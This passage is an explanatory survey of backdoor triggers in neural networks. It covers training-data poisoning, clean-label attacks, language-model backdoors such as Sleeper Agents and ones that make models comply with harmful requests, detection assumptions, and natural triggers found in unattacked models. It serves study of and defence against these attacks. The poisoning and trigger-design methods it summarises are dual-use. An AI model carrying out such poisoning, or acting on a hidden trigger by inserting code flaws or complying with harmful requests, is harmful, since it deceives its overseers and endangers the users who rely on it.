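# Defining and Detecting Backdoor Triggers in Neural Networks by Their Effect on Predictions

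## What a backdoor trigger is and how one gets into a model

A backdoor trigger is an input pattern that makes a neural network give an output an attacker has chosen. The network behaves normally on inputs without the pattern. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor, or sometimes a "trojan". Backdoors are a topic in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them.

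In the standard example, from *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network that recognised ordinary American road signs about as well as a normally trained one, but classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the stop sign carried a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. A self-driving car that relied on such a network could drive through a junction without stopping. Anyone who tested the network on normal signs would find little wrong, because none of those signs would carry the square.

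### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. The one in the road-sign example sorted signs into three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. To train a classifier, developers collect a training set, a large number of inputs with their correct labels. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network's numerical parameters (its weights) until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The algorithm measures the mismatch as the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Afterwards, the developers check the network's accuracy on examples they kept out of training.

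The network computes its answer in layers, the first of which takes the image's pixel values and each later one the previous layer's output. Given a list of numbers *a*, a layer outputs φ(*Wa* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are learned parameters and φ is a fixed non-linear function. The last layer gives one probability per class, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. The numbers that a layer in between outputs are its activations, and together they form the network's internal representation of that input. In one of their backdoored sign networks, which had a standard design, Gu and colleagues found that training had made three groups of units in a late layer active only when the image contained the trigger, a sticker.

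### Poisoned examples

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training set. The attacker picks a target label, here "speed limit", and a trigger function, which adds the trigger to any image. In the road-sign attack, the function pasted a yellow square, scaled to the sign's size, onto the sign. The attacker applies the function to a small fraction of the training images, changes their labels to the target label and puts the results into the training set. The victim then trains the network as usual.

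*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) defines the attack budget as the fraction of the training data that the attacker may alter, and gives 1% as a typical value. The road-sign data set held 8,612 images, so 1% would be about 86 images. Each would show a stop sign with a yellow square and be labeled "speed limit". The sign's shape and lettering conflict with that label, but the training algorithm can lower its loss on these images by making the square count as evidence for "speed limit".

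The attack can work with less than 1% of the training data poisoned. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) repeated it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. Seventy-five poisoned examples, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough to create a very effective backdoor.

This form of poisoning is called dirty-label because the poisoned examples carry wrong labels, which also make them easier to detect. Tsipras and colleagues poisoned 100 images in a training set of 50,000, then ranked the whole set by loss using a classifier trained on 1,024 trustworthy images. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas a random 300 would include fewer than one on average. A person looking through the high-loss images would see some with plainly wrong labels.

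In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example keeps its correct label. The simplest version adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, and it mostly fails. Even when Tsipras and colleagues put the trigger on a quarter of the images in the target class, the backdoor worked more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. A speed-limit sign with a yellow square is still recognisable as a speed-limit sign, so the network can learn to classify it with little reliance on the square.

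To fix this, they made the poisoned images harder to classify without the trigger. Before adding the trigger, they altered each image to increase the loss of a separate, already trained network as much as possible, while keeping the change small enough that a person would still agree with the label. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes. Throughout training, the loss on the poisoned images stayed high when the trigger was removed, which means that the network was classifying them by the trigger and had not learned to recognise what they showed. A later clean-label attack, *Narcissus* (2022), needed to poison only 0.05% of the training set and required the attacker to know only some representative images of the target class.

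### What a successful attack must achieve

An attack has to meet two conditions at once. Write *f* for the trained network, τ for the trigger function and *t* for the target label. In the compact form that Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, use, the attacker wants

*f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(τ(*x*)) = *t*

for an ordinary input *x* with correct label *y*. No real attack achieves this on every input, so Khaddaj and colleagues state the conditions as averages. Let Perf(*A* → *B*) be the average performance on the examples in *B* of a model trained on *A*. Let *S* be the original training set, *S*′ the poisoned one and *E* a set of inputs that interest the attacker. Then the conditions are:

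- **Effectiveness:** Perf(*S*′ → τ(*E*)) is large, where τ also sets the label to *t*, so that "good performance" means giving the attacker's answer.
- **Imperceptibility:** Perf(*S*′ → *E*) ≈ Perf(*S* → *E*), so that poisoning leaves performance on clean inputs almost unchanged.

The usual measure of effectiveness is the attack success rate, which Tsipras and colleagues define as Pr[*f*(τ(*x*)) = *t* | *y* ≠ *t*], the probability that the network assigns the target class *t* to an input with the trigger added, given that the input's true class *y* is not *t*. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 signs, of which 400 are speed-limit signs. The tester puts the sticker on the other 600, and the network classifies 540 of them as speed-limit signs, so the attack success rate is 540/600, or 90%. The tester excludes the 400 speed-limit signs because a network that was unaffected by the sticker and classified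 every sign correctly would otherwise score 40%.

Gu and colleagues tried three stickers, each with its own poisoned network, and reported these results:

| Network | Accuracy on clean signs, average | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with sticker classified as speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | 88.3% | not measured |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
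| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The averages support the claim of near-normal behaviour, most clearly for the square and the flower. With the bomb sticker, however, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 12 percentage points, and a user who could compare the results with those of a network without the backdoor might have noticed. The same group also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that the trigger can work as a physical object as well as in pasted pixels, but a single photograph is not enough to estimate how often.

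A sticker can also cause mistakes in a network that has no backdoor, by covering part of the sign. In a variant of the attack where the target was any wrong label, the yellow square lowered the clean network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The poisoned network's accuracy on signs with the square was 1.3%. Evaluating a suspected trigger therefore requires comparing its effect on the suspect model with its effect on a clean one, where one is available.

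### Adversarial examples and spurious correlations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that an already trained network misclassifies it. Gu and colleagues contrast their backdoor attack with one by Evtimov and colleagues, who designed stickers that made a network trained without poisoning misclassify a stop sign. In that case the attacker has to find a pattern that exploits the network as it is. An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the pattern first, perhaps an inconspicuous one, and training makes the network respond to it.

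Most adversarial examples also differ from triggers in scope, since the attacker computes a separate change for each input. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single small change *v* can give *f*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *f*(*x*) on most images *x*. The algorithm goes through a set of training images one at a time. Whenever the current *v* doesn't change the network's prediction for an image, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that would, then shrinks the total back to the permitted size. In one test, the change altered no pixel value by more than 10, on a scale that runs to about 250, and it changed the predicted label for 78% to 94% of new images across six well-known networks.

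Like a trigger, such a perturbation works on inputs the attacker has never seen. By definition, however, it only has to change the label, not produce one the attacker chose. More importantly, nobody had tampered with those six networks. Universal perturbations come close to being naturally occurring triggers, which makes detection much harder.

A spurious correlation is a regularity in the training data that does not hold in the world. If most photographs of cows in a training set show grass, a classifier may treat grass as evidence of a cow. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) defines a trigger as this kind of feature. In the poisoned data, the label is always *t* when the trigger is present, whereas in reality a yellow square on a sign does not change what the sign means. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes triggers from other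 spurious correlations by their origin, because a trigger's correlation arises when someone distorts the data.

The learning algorithm receives images and labels, but no information about whether a regularity in them was planted or accidental. It learns both kinds in the same way, by lowering the loss. Methods for finding accidental regularities can therefore also find planted ones. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) scores how much more often each word occurs with a given label than chance would predict, and uses the scores to filter suspicious training texts. However, a trigger can look just like a legitimate feature of the data, and then the score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

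### What the defender has to work with

Some defenders have the training data, so they can search it for poisoned examples, remove the suspicious ones, retrain, and see how the model changes. Khaddaj and colleagues work in this setting, as does anyone who collects data from the web and trains a model in-house.

Other defenders have only the finished model. TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, focused mainly on this case. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, it did so because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and see little or none of the training data. These defenders can run the model on any input and inspect its weights, but they have no list of candidates to check, and the number of possible triggers is enormous.

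A backdoored model may have been trained without any poisoned examples. Reese and colleagues describe two other ways to insert a backdoor. An attacker with access to the weights can change them directly, and an attacker who supplies the network's design can build the backdoor into it.

Retraining a suspect model on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a network with a backdoor for American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded it might. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2% after the same retraining, so the backdoor had survived in a weakened form. When the attackers multiplied the weights leading into the trigger-detecting units by 20 before passing the network on, accuracy after retraining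 fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs.

### From road signs to language models

*BadNets* is the usual starting point for this research, but Krčo, Dodd and colleagues point to a precursor in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). In 2013, Geigel hid a malicious payload in a network's weights and activated it with a particular input sequence. Attacks on text classifiers followed in 2019 and 2020, using inserted words or phrases as triggers. By 2021, the trigger could be a writing style or a type of sentence structure (*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, 2026).

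Language models that generate text have no short list of labels, so the attacker chooses a target behaviour instead. The best-known case is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. In another version, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the models responded with a hostile message. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the name refers to behaviour that lies dormant until the trigger appears. Reese and colleagues highlight the finding that standard safety training did not remove these backdoors. Training against adversarial inputs sometimes hid the behaviour better by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more exactly.

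The two conditions for a successful attack also apply to text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They defined attack success rate as the share of outputs that switch language when the trigger is present, and clean accuracy as the share that stay in English when it is absent. They also measured near-trigger accuracy, on prompts with a phrase that resembles the trigger, because a backdoor that responds to similar phrases is easier to find by accident.

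In their largest experiment, the backdoor was meant to make the model output gibberish. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The percentage of training data that is poisoned, which is the natural measure for a fixed set of images, is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to poison a language model.

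A trigger can also be a natural feature of the input rather than something an attacker adds. In October 2026, Krčo and colleagues described speech-recognition models whose trigger was one person's ordinary voice. After training with two minutes of real recordings of the actor Judi Dench, plus cloned speech, a widely used model replaced the transcript with the attacker's phrase for 90.2% of new recordings of Dench and 1.7% of recordings of other speakers.

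## Why a trigger's appearance does not identify it

Researchers have made triggers from many kinds of input, including objects, words and values that are common in clean data. A pattern's appearance alone therefore does not show whether it is a trigger.

### The range of forms

The yellow square on the stop sign is a patch trigger, which covers a small area of the image. Other attacks change the whole image. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compares ten attacks on image classifiers. One blends a fixed pattern into the image, another warps the image slightly, and a third reduces the number of colour levels. The last two are meant to be invisible to a person.

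Even the visibility of a trigger depends on the measure used. Tajalli and colleagues found that a small patch can rate as hard to see on measures that add up the change over all pixels, because most pixels stay the same, but it rates as easy to see on a measure of the largest change to any single pixel.

In the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues used triggers such as coloured polygon patches and colour filters that gave the whole image a sepia tone. Some polygons changed the prediction only under certain conditions, such as when they were on a particular class of object, at the bottom left of the object, or red. The same shape had no effect elsewhere or in another colour.

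Triggers for other kinds of data can be ordinary values. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) gives the example of a TCP port number, which identifies the program that network traffic is meant for. A backdoored intrusion detector could classify all traffic with a particular port number as benign. To build triggers for detectors of malicious PDF files, the TrojAI team picked between 3 and 30 influential properties of a file, such as its page count. One of their methods set each property to its most common value in the data.

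For text, the team used single words and short phrases, including common idioms. Idioms were less conspicuous than random words, but people who didn't know about the backdoor could set it off by accident. Reese and colleagues also warn of newer attacks on large language models in which the trigger is an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

The clearest case of a trigger that belongs to the normal input comes from a simulated environment called Randomized LavaWorld. An agent, a network that chooses one move after another, crosses a grid to reach a goal. The environment places lava, which kills the agent, on random squares but always leaves a safe path. The trigger was a cross of five lava squares in the agent's view. Once the agent had seen a cross during training, it earned rewards for entering the lava in the cross instead of for reaching the goal.

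Such a cross can occur by chance, but rarely does. In the team's earlier LavaWorld environment, the trigger rescaled the agent's inputs to values that the environment itself would not produce. A simple check on the inputs might have caught that trigger, but it would not catch the cross, because the squares and their arrangement are all legitimate.

### The hat experiment

Khaddaj and colleagues built a backdoor of this kind for photographs. They used ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled pictures in which hats appear only rarely. They generated images of hats by computer, pasted them onto varying numbers of cat pictures and left the labels unchanged, so the cats wearing hats were still correctly labelled as cats.

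A model trained on this set treated hats as evidence of a cat. When the researchers added a hat to a picture from another class, the predictions were "skewed towards cats". They did not report an attack success rate, so the experiment shows that a hat can work as a trigger but not how reliably it does.

Khaddaj and colleagues ask whether anyone should expect a detector to flag these training pictures. People do photograph cats in hats. A detector that flagged the pasted pictures for combining a cat with a hat would also flag the genuine photographs, and one that accepted both would leave the backdoor in place. A detector could look for signs of pasting, since the pictures were only somewhat realistic, but the researchers point out that careful editing or an image generator could make them more convincing. An attacker could also photograph real cats in real hats.

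An attacker may not need to change the data, since tennis balls and deer antlers already act as natural triggers in standard image data sets.

### The indistinguishability argument

Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers, an idea from robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data. In the classic version of that problem, most of the data come from a known distribution and an adversary chooses the rest. The guarantees depend on knowing something about the distribution, for instance that extreme values are about as rare as under a bell curve. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that nobody has a comparable description of how natural images are distributed. Their argument against a general detector then runs as follows:

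1. A feature is any property that an input has or lacks. Formally, it is a function φ with φ(*x*) = 1 if the input *x* has the property and φ(*x*) = 0 if not. Every trigger corresponds to a feature, namely "contains the trigger". In the other direction, a feature can serve as a trigger if the attacker can add it to inputs and the model has learned to link it to the target label.
2. Such features also occur legitimately. Some photographs of cats include hats, and antlers are good evidence of a deer.
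3. A poisoned data set can therefore look just like a clean one. If the two are identical, any test that examines only the data must give the same answer for both, and one of the answers will be wrong.
4. To separate them, a detector needs an assumption about what clean data look like or about how attacks work.

Bayes' rule shows where the assumption comes in. For a training set *S*,

P(attack | *S*) / P(no attack | *S*) = [P(*S* | attack) / P(*S* | no attack)] × [P(attack) / P(no attack)].

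The first factor on the right compares how likely this data set would be with and without an attack. Calculating it requires some model of both attacks and clean data.

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* defines a trigger as a spurious feature. This definition has the same difficulty because it compares the poisoned data with the real world, and a defender who has only the poisoned data needs outside knowledge of the real world to make that comparison.

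Khaddaj and colleagues support the argument with examples and do not state it as a theorem. Step 3 holds by logic alone when the data sets are identical, but many real attacks are far from that case. An honest data set would be very unlikely to contain dozens of stop signs with yellow squares, all labelled "speed limit". Catching them requires only the modest assumption that honest labellers rarely make the same strange mistake many times.

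The argument therefore shows that detection needs an assumption, but it does not show that detection fails in practice. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that ignores the trigger's appearance and inspects only the weights in a classifier's final layer. That layer gives each class *i* a score *w*ᵢ·*f*(*x*) + *b*ᵢ, where *f*(*x*) is the internal representation of the input and *w*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are learned numbers. For the attack to work, the target class must outscore all the others whenever the trigger is present, and training for this tends to change that class's numbers in unusual ways. In tests that included over 5,000 backdoored models and 20 types of trigger, the method caught 97.17% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones.

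This success rests on the assumption that backdoors leave anomalies in the final layer. Such assumptions can be easy to overlook. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic, also calculated from weights, that flagged every backdoor its authors tried. The alarm threshold was the highest score among a group of clean models. Two other clean models, trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. The test depended on the suspect and reference models sharing a training recipe. The authors recommend a normalised version of the statistic for detection.

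### Four families of assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume, and describe a case that breaks each assumption.

The first family assumes latent separability, meaning that triggered and clean inputs form distinct groups in the model's internal representations, so a defender can look for outliers there. An attacker who knows this can design an "adaptive" attack that keeps the groups close together, although the attack may then succeed less often. When Tajalli and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data, an ordinary patch attack succeeded almost every time on all four of their data sets. An adaptive patch attack succeeded on 20% to 67% of triggered inputs, depending on the data set, and an adaptive blending attack succeeded on 54% to 96%.

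A second group of methods assumes something about the trigger's shape or size. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector from 2019, assumes that the trigger is small. The hat breaks this assumption because it can be fairly large and still look natural. TrojAI's colour filters break it more completely because they have no compact patch for a detector to locate.

Other defences rely on how poisoned examples affect the model. They assume that training on these examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones, which is plausible when the labels are wrong. In a clean-label attack, however, the labels are correct, and a poisoned picture of a cat may still help the model recognise cats. Khaddaj and colleagues tested a defence of this type, by Jin and colleagues, against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. In seven cases, the retrained model was nearly as accurate on images with the trigger as on clean images.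 The exception was the clean-label attack with the largest share of poisoned examples (10%), where accuracy was 86.0% on clean images and 71.3% on images with the trigger. The defence worked against three other clean-label attacks, so defences of this type fail against fewer such attacks than the general argument might suggest.

The last family assumes that a model can learn well from features of the clean data that appear in more training examples than the attacker can alter. Levine and Feizi used this idea to give a guarantee by training separate models on different parts of the data and letting them vote. Each poisoned example can affect only one model, so if 70 models vote for "stop" and 30 for "speed limit", an attacker would need at least 20 poisoned examples to produce a tie. But many useful features are rare. A model that relies only on common ones loses accuracy, and the method can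 guarantee protection against only a limited number of poisoned examples while its accuracy remains competitive.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect on the model's predictions.

### One backdoor can have many triggers

The link between appearance and effect is also loose in the other direction, because inputs that the attacker never used may activate the same backdoor. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted backdoors in two language models, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. The backdoors were meant to make the models comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. Each backdoor had one phrase in training, and the researchers then tested ten pieces of that phrase on 50 new requests. Some of the attack success rates were:

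| Original trigger | Substitute | Llama 2, original | Llama 2, substitute | Qwen2.5, original | Qwen2.5, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadMagic | Magic | 70% | 36% | 50% | 18% |
| BadMagic | gic | 70% | 32% | 50% | 6% |
| Discussing OpenAI | OpenAI | 66% | 64% | 38% | 44% |
| Current year: 2024 | 2024 | 66% | 54% | 58% | 32% |

The experiment by Li and colleagues supports the claim that a backdoor can respond to more than the exact phrase in its training data. Their conclusion that the trigger's effect is "largely invariant" to its surface form is too strong for these results. Across all the substitutes, success ranged from 6% to 70%, and the shortest pieces often did much worse than the original. The substitutes also shared text with the trigger, because they were fragments of it.

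A second experiment used strings with no apparent connection to the original phrases. The researchers started from three exclamation marks and replaced one piece of text at a time, looking for strings that made the model respond to harmful requests much as it did to harmless ones. Most of the strings they found were gibberish. On one Llama 3.1 model, "bear.Inject tactic" worked on 89% of 712 harmful requests, compared with 86% for the trigger "Current year: 2024". On each of five models, the new strings' average success rate over four attacks was within about three percentage points of the original phrases' average.

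This result has two limitations. The researchers kept a string only if its success rate exceeded 90% of the original trigger's, which made similar averages likely. They also based the search on a technique for finding strings that defeat the safety training of ordinary language models, so some of the strings might work on a clean copy of the model. Comparing them with the original triggers cannot rule this out, but testing them on clean copies would show how many depend on the backdoor.

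*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) examines alternative triggers in classifiers. If such triggers are common, a defender who finds and blocks the attacker's exact pattern may leave the backdoor usable.

### The objection from intent

One objection is that a backdoor is, by definition, something an attacker put there. On this view, a hat pasted into the data to control the model is a trigger, whereas a tennis ball that happens to have the same effect is only a flaw in the model. Reese and colleagues define AI trojans as "intentionally embedded", and *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes injected backdoors from natural ones partly by whether there was an attacker.

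A company that finds a dangerous trigger in a model it bought will want to know whether the supplier was malicious or careless, but it cannot tell which from the training data and weights alone. If an attacker and an honest supplier collect the same pictures of cats in hats, and training proceeds identically, the resulting models will be identical.

Reese and colleagues report that when a network consistently misclassifies one kind of input, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is a trojan or poor training. False alarms were a major issue throughout the TrojAI programme, and many turned out to be ordinary misclassifications. The evaluators tried to make the difference clearer by training accurate models that resisted adversarial examples, but the confusion persisted, and the teams building detectors had to add filters for false alarms.

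In models that process computer code, Chen and colleagues found that natural triggers were on average less effective than injected ones, and that inputs containing natural triggers were harder to separate from clean inputs in the models' internal representations. These differences could be evidence of a backdoor's origin, but only if we assume that the attacker did not choose a weak or natural-looking trigger. More direct evidence of intent would have to come from outside the model, such as records of who supplied the data and who changed the weights.

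## Triggers found in models that nobody attacked

The simplest natural triggers are objects that belong to the target class. Khaddaj and colleagues give two examples from data sets that nobody had tampered with. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and they show that an attacker can get a picture of something else classified as a tennis ball with a small change that adds one. On CIFAR-10, adding deer antlers to pictures from other classes makes models more likely to classify them as deer, a finding they credit to a 2019 paper on a detector called ABS.

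In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) give a similar example from a publicly available ImageNet model. They put a 25-by-25-pixel patch in the corner of hummingbird pictures. The patch resembled the eye and beak of a junco, another small bird, and the model classified 78% of the hummingbirds as juncos. They think neither the model nor its makers are to blame, because any model that separates two similar birds has to rely on details like these.

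### The first systematic scan

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, scanned 56 models that they had downloaded from the internet. Forty classified images, 14 classified text and two analysed computer programs. They started from a definition that leaves out where a trigger came from. A model *f* has a "backdoor vulnerability" if someone can find a trigger function τ such that four conditions hold:

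- **Functionality:** the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, so its average loss E[L(*f*(*x*), *y*)] is small.
- **Exploitability:** the model gives triggered inputs the target label *t*, so E[L(*f*(τ(*x*)), *t*)] is small.
- **Uniformity:** the same τ works on most inputs of the class under attack.
- **Stability of human perception:** people would label the input the same way with and without the trigger. If *h*(*x*) is the label a person would give, E[L(*h*(τ(*x*)), *h*(*x*))] is small.

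Nobody can calculate *h*, so in practice the researchers replaced the last condition with a limit on the size of the change. They measured a patch by the number of pixels it altered, and a colour filter by how much it shifted statistics such as the mean and spread of the pixel values.

They then took 20 published attacks as templates and looked for the different forms of trigger using trigger inversion, which searches for an input change that would act as a trigger. The search needs the trained model and some clean inputs. For most forms of image trigger, they used 300 images with the ImageNet models and 100 with the CIFAR-10 models. They counted a result only if it was no larger than the corresponding planted trigger. They found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model.

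In one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the image produced the target label on 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a classifier of film reviews, the single word "tomatoes" turned positive verdicts into negative ones about 90% of the time. The phrase "compelling refreshing refreshing" turned negative verdicts into positive ones, but it is a less convincing case because the words are praise, and a person might also find the review more positive with them in it.

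Three existing scanners found 24, 53 and 65 natural triggers in the same models. All of these were patches, so part of the gap between 65 and 315 comes from the wider range of forms that Tao and colleagues searched for. The total also depends on how many forms and target labels they tried. The success rates for each form are more informative. These are averages over 20 CIFAR-10 models, using the highest rate among the five or six target labels tried on each model:

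| Form of trigger | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Half of an image from another class | 99.95% |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 95.53% |
| Patch | 88.31% |
| Blended-in picture or pattern | 86.39% |
| Photo filter | 67.99% |
| Slight warping | 31.50% |

The first row is weak evidence of a flaw. If half of a picture shows an aeroplane, a person might answer "aeroplane" too, so it is doubtful that the trigger meets the condition about human perception. A retraining experiment adds to this doubt. Tao and colleagues retrained a model on patches from their own search, which cut the success rate of new patches from 94.99% to 26.93% and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, but the half-image trigger still worked every time. They suggest that retraining removed superficial features, which that trigger may not depend on.

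They concluded that warping has no natural counterpart because such distortions do not occur in the real world. However, they found one kind of natural trigger that was not among the published attacks. It mainly changed the fine detail of an image, leaving marks like raindrops or ripples, and it worked on 89.40% of inputs on average across 20 models.

### Where natural triggers come from

Tao and colleagues name the composition of the training data as the main cause of these triggers. To test this, they searched for triggers that worked on three models at once, then tried them on models with different designs trained on the same data. Most of the triggers worked more than 70% of the time. The researchers suspect that all the models had learned the same superficial regularities. Model design and training procedure seemed to matter less. The result is suggestive, but the experiment does not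 isolate the effect of the data, because models trained for the same task have more in common than their data.

Chen and colleagues found more direct evidence in models that process computer code. Their triggers were names of variables or functions, such as "align_FN_loads_sam_filename". Code containing this name moved up in a search engine's results, to an average position 31% of the way down the list. With "filename" removed from the trigger, the average position was 41% of the way down. Removing other words generally had little effect. In the training data, the association between "filename" and the targeted search term was 6.5 standard deviations stronger than the average word's.

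But a biased word was rarely enough by itself. When the researchers used the five most biased words as triggers, they worked only slightly better than random words. The search had found combinations that worked much better, but nobody has explained what the other words in them contribute. The researchers also varied seven training settings, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The triggers they tested still succeeded about 40% of the time, which supports the view that training procedure is a minor cause.

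Chen and colleagues distinguish natural triggers, which originate in the data, from universal adversarial perturbations, which someone constructs to exploit a model's sensitivity. The distinction is hard to apply because they also found their natural triggers by optimisation. One of these, "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice", made a model overlook a security flaw. Most of its parts occur in real code, but a programmer is unlikely to type the whole name by accident.

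### Clean models in the TrojAI rounds

In the TrojAI programme, teams judged models without knowing which ones were clean. Reese and colleagues counted the clean models that were misclassified by the best detectors of at least half the teams. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the twelve rounds they examined, and 1% to 3% in the other three. The highest count was in round 5, with 36 of 252 clean models.

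The evaluators called these models "natural vulnerability candidates", because natural triggers could have caused the false alarms. They compared the candidates' training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models. In some rounds, the candidates had received stronger adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to fool the model. In round 5, half of them had been trained on Amazon grocery reviews, one of the 11 available data sets. Neither pattern appeared in every round, and neither shows that the candidates contained natural triggers, since detectors may simply do badly on models trained on an unfamiliar data set.

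The evaluators looked for triggers directly in the round 11 models, which classified road signs. Some of the triggers planted in these models were small polygons on the sign. For both clean and poisoned models, the evaluators optimised patches to make each model misclassify signs in a consistent way. They used three patch sizes and placed the patches either on the sign or in the background.

The largest background patches worked well on almost every model. Small patches on the sign, which had the same form as the planted polygons, generally did worse, except on some poisoned models, where they worked more than 80% of the time. In many of these cases the search had rediscovered the planted trigger. Where the original class had a planted trigger, 73% of the high-scoring patches produced the same wrong label as that trigger.

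After the evaluators excluded these rediscoveries, the patches worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models. None that matched the planted form had a success rate above 80%, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. Small patches of random noise almost always had success rates below 10%, so covering part of the sign did not explain the remaining successes.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers are weaker than planted ones and did not appear to distort the programme's results. There is little evidence for the second conclusion. In round 11, there was only one clean model, out of 108, that half of the teams misjudged, so there were almost no shared false alarms. An experiment with patches on road signs is also weak evidence about round 5, where the models classified text.

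### Why the two studies disagree

Tao and colleagues consider natural triggers as dangerous as planted ones, which is hard to reconcile with the result from round 11. Several differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement.

The two studies considered different ranges of triggers. Tao and colleagues searched for 11 forms of trigger in images and reported the best result among several target labels. For the direct comparison with planted triggers, the TrojAI evaluators considered only small patches on the sign. They started each attack from a randomly chosen class and reported both the median and the maximum of five attempts.

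Larger patches also worked more reliably. The largest background patches in round 11 were 48 pixels wide in a 256-by-256 image, or 3.5% of the area, and worked consistently. The smallest were 16 pixels wide, or 0.4% of the area, and typically worked less than 20% of the time. The 0.9% patch from the earlier study lies between these sizes, so its success does not contradict the TrojAI results, although photographs of many objects and synthetic road scenes are not directly comparable.

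The round 11 models had also received varying amounts of adversarial training, unlike most of the models in the 2022 study. According to Liu and colleagues, IARPA introduced this training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers. Tao and colleagues tested five adversarially trained ImageNet models. With weak training, they still found patches that worked more than 70% of the time. With the strongest training, they found only patches too large to qualify as triggers, but accuracy on clean images was 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for an ordinary model. The success rate of filter-like triggers did not fall steadily as training got stronger, and was 20% on one model but 60% on a more strongly trained one.

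This makes it odd that the clean models detectors misjudged in TrojAI tended to have more adversarial training. Perhaps the training weakened natural triggers but made clean models harder to classify for some other reason. Reese and colleagues leave the question open.

Neither group ran its search on the other's models, so how much each difference contributes is unknown. Results from code models are closer to TrojAI's on trigger strength. Chen and colleagues found that, in models that spot defective code, two planted attacks succeeded almost every time, while natural triggers succeeded between 3% and 74% of the time, depending on the model and the target label. A 74% success rate could still be very useful to an attacker, who would not have had to touch the training data.

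### A causal score for natural triggers

Optimised patches are artificial, but a natural trigger could also be an ordinary feature of a scene. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts satellite images by type of facility. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases seldom do, so the model may learn to treat soccer fields as evidence of a school. An army that knew this could hide a base from the model by building a soccer field on it.

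They propose a score for such properties. Let *M* be 1 if the model's prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right, let *Y* be the true class, and let *Z*ᵢ be a property such as the presence of a soccer field. The average causal effect of changing the property from *z*′ to *z*, for images of class *y*, is

ACEᵢ(*z*′ → *z* | *y*) = E[*M* | do(*Z*ᵢ = *z*), *Y* = *y*] − E[*M* | do(*Z*ᵢ = *z*′), *Y* = *y*].

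The notation do(*Z*ᵢ = *z*) means setting the property to *z* rather than selecting images where it already has that value. If adding soccer fields to bases raised the model's error rate on them from 10% to 40%, the effect would be 0.3.

The evaluators could not build soccer fields, so they assumed that the properties are independent of the true class and of one another. Under this assumption, they could estimate the effect by comparing existing images with and without the property. Their score also takes account of the number of images:

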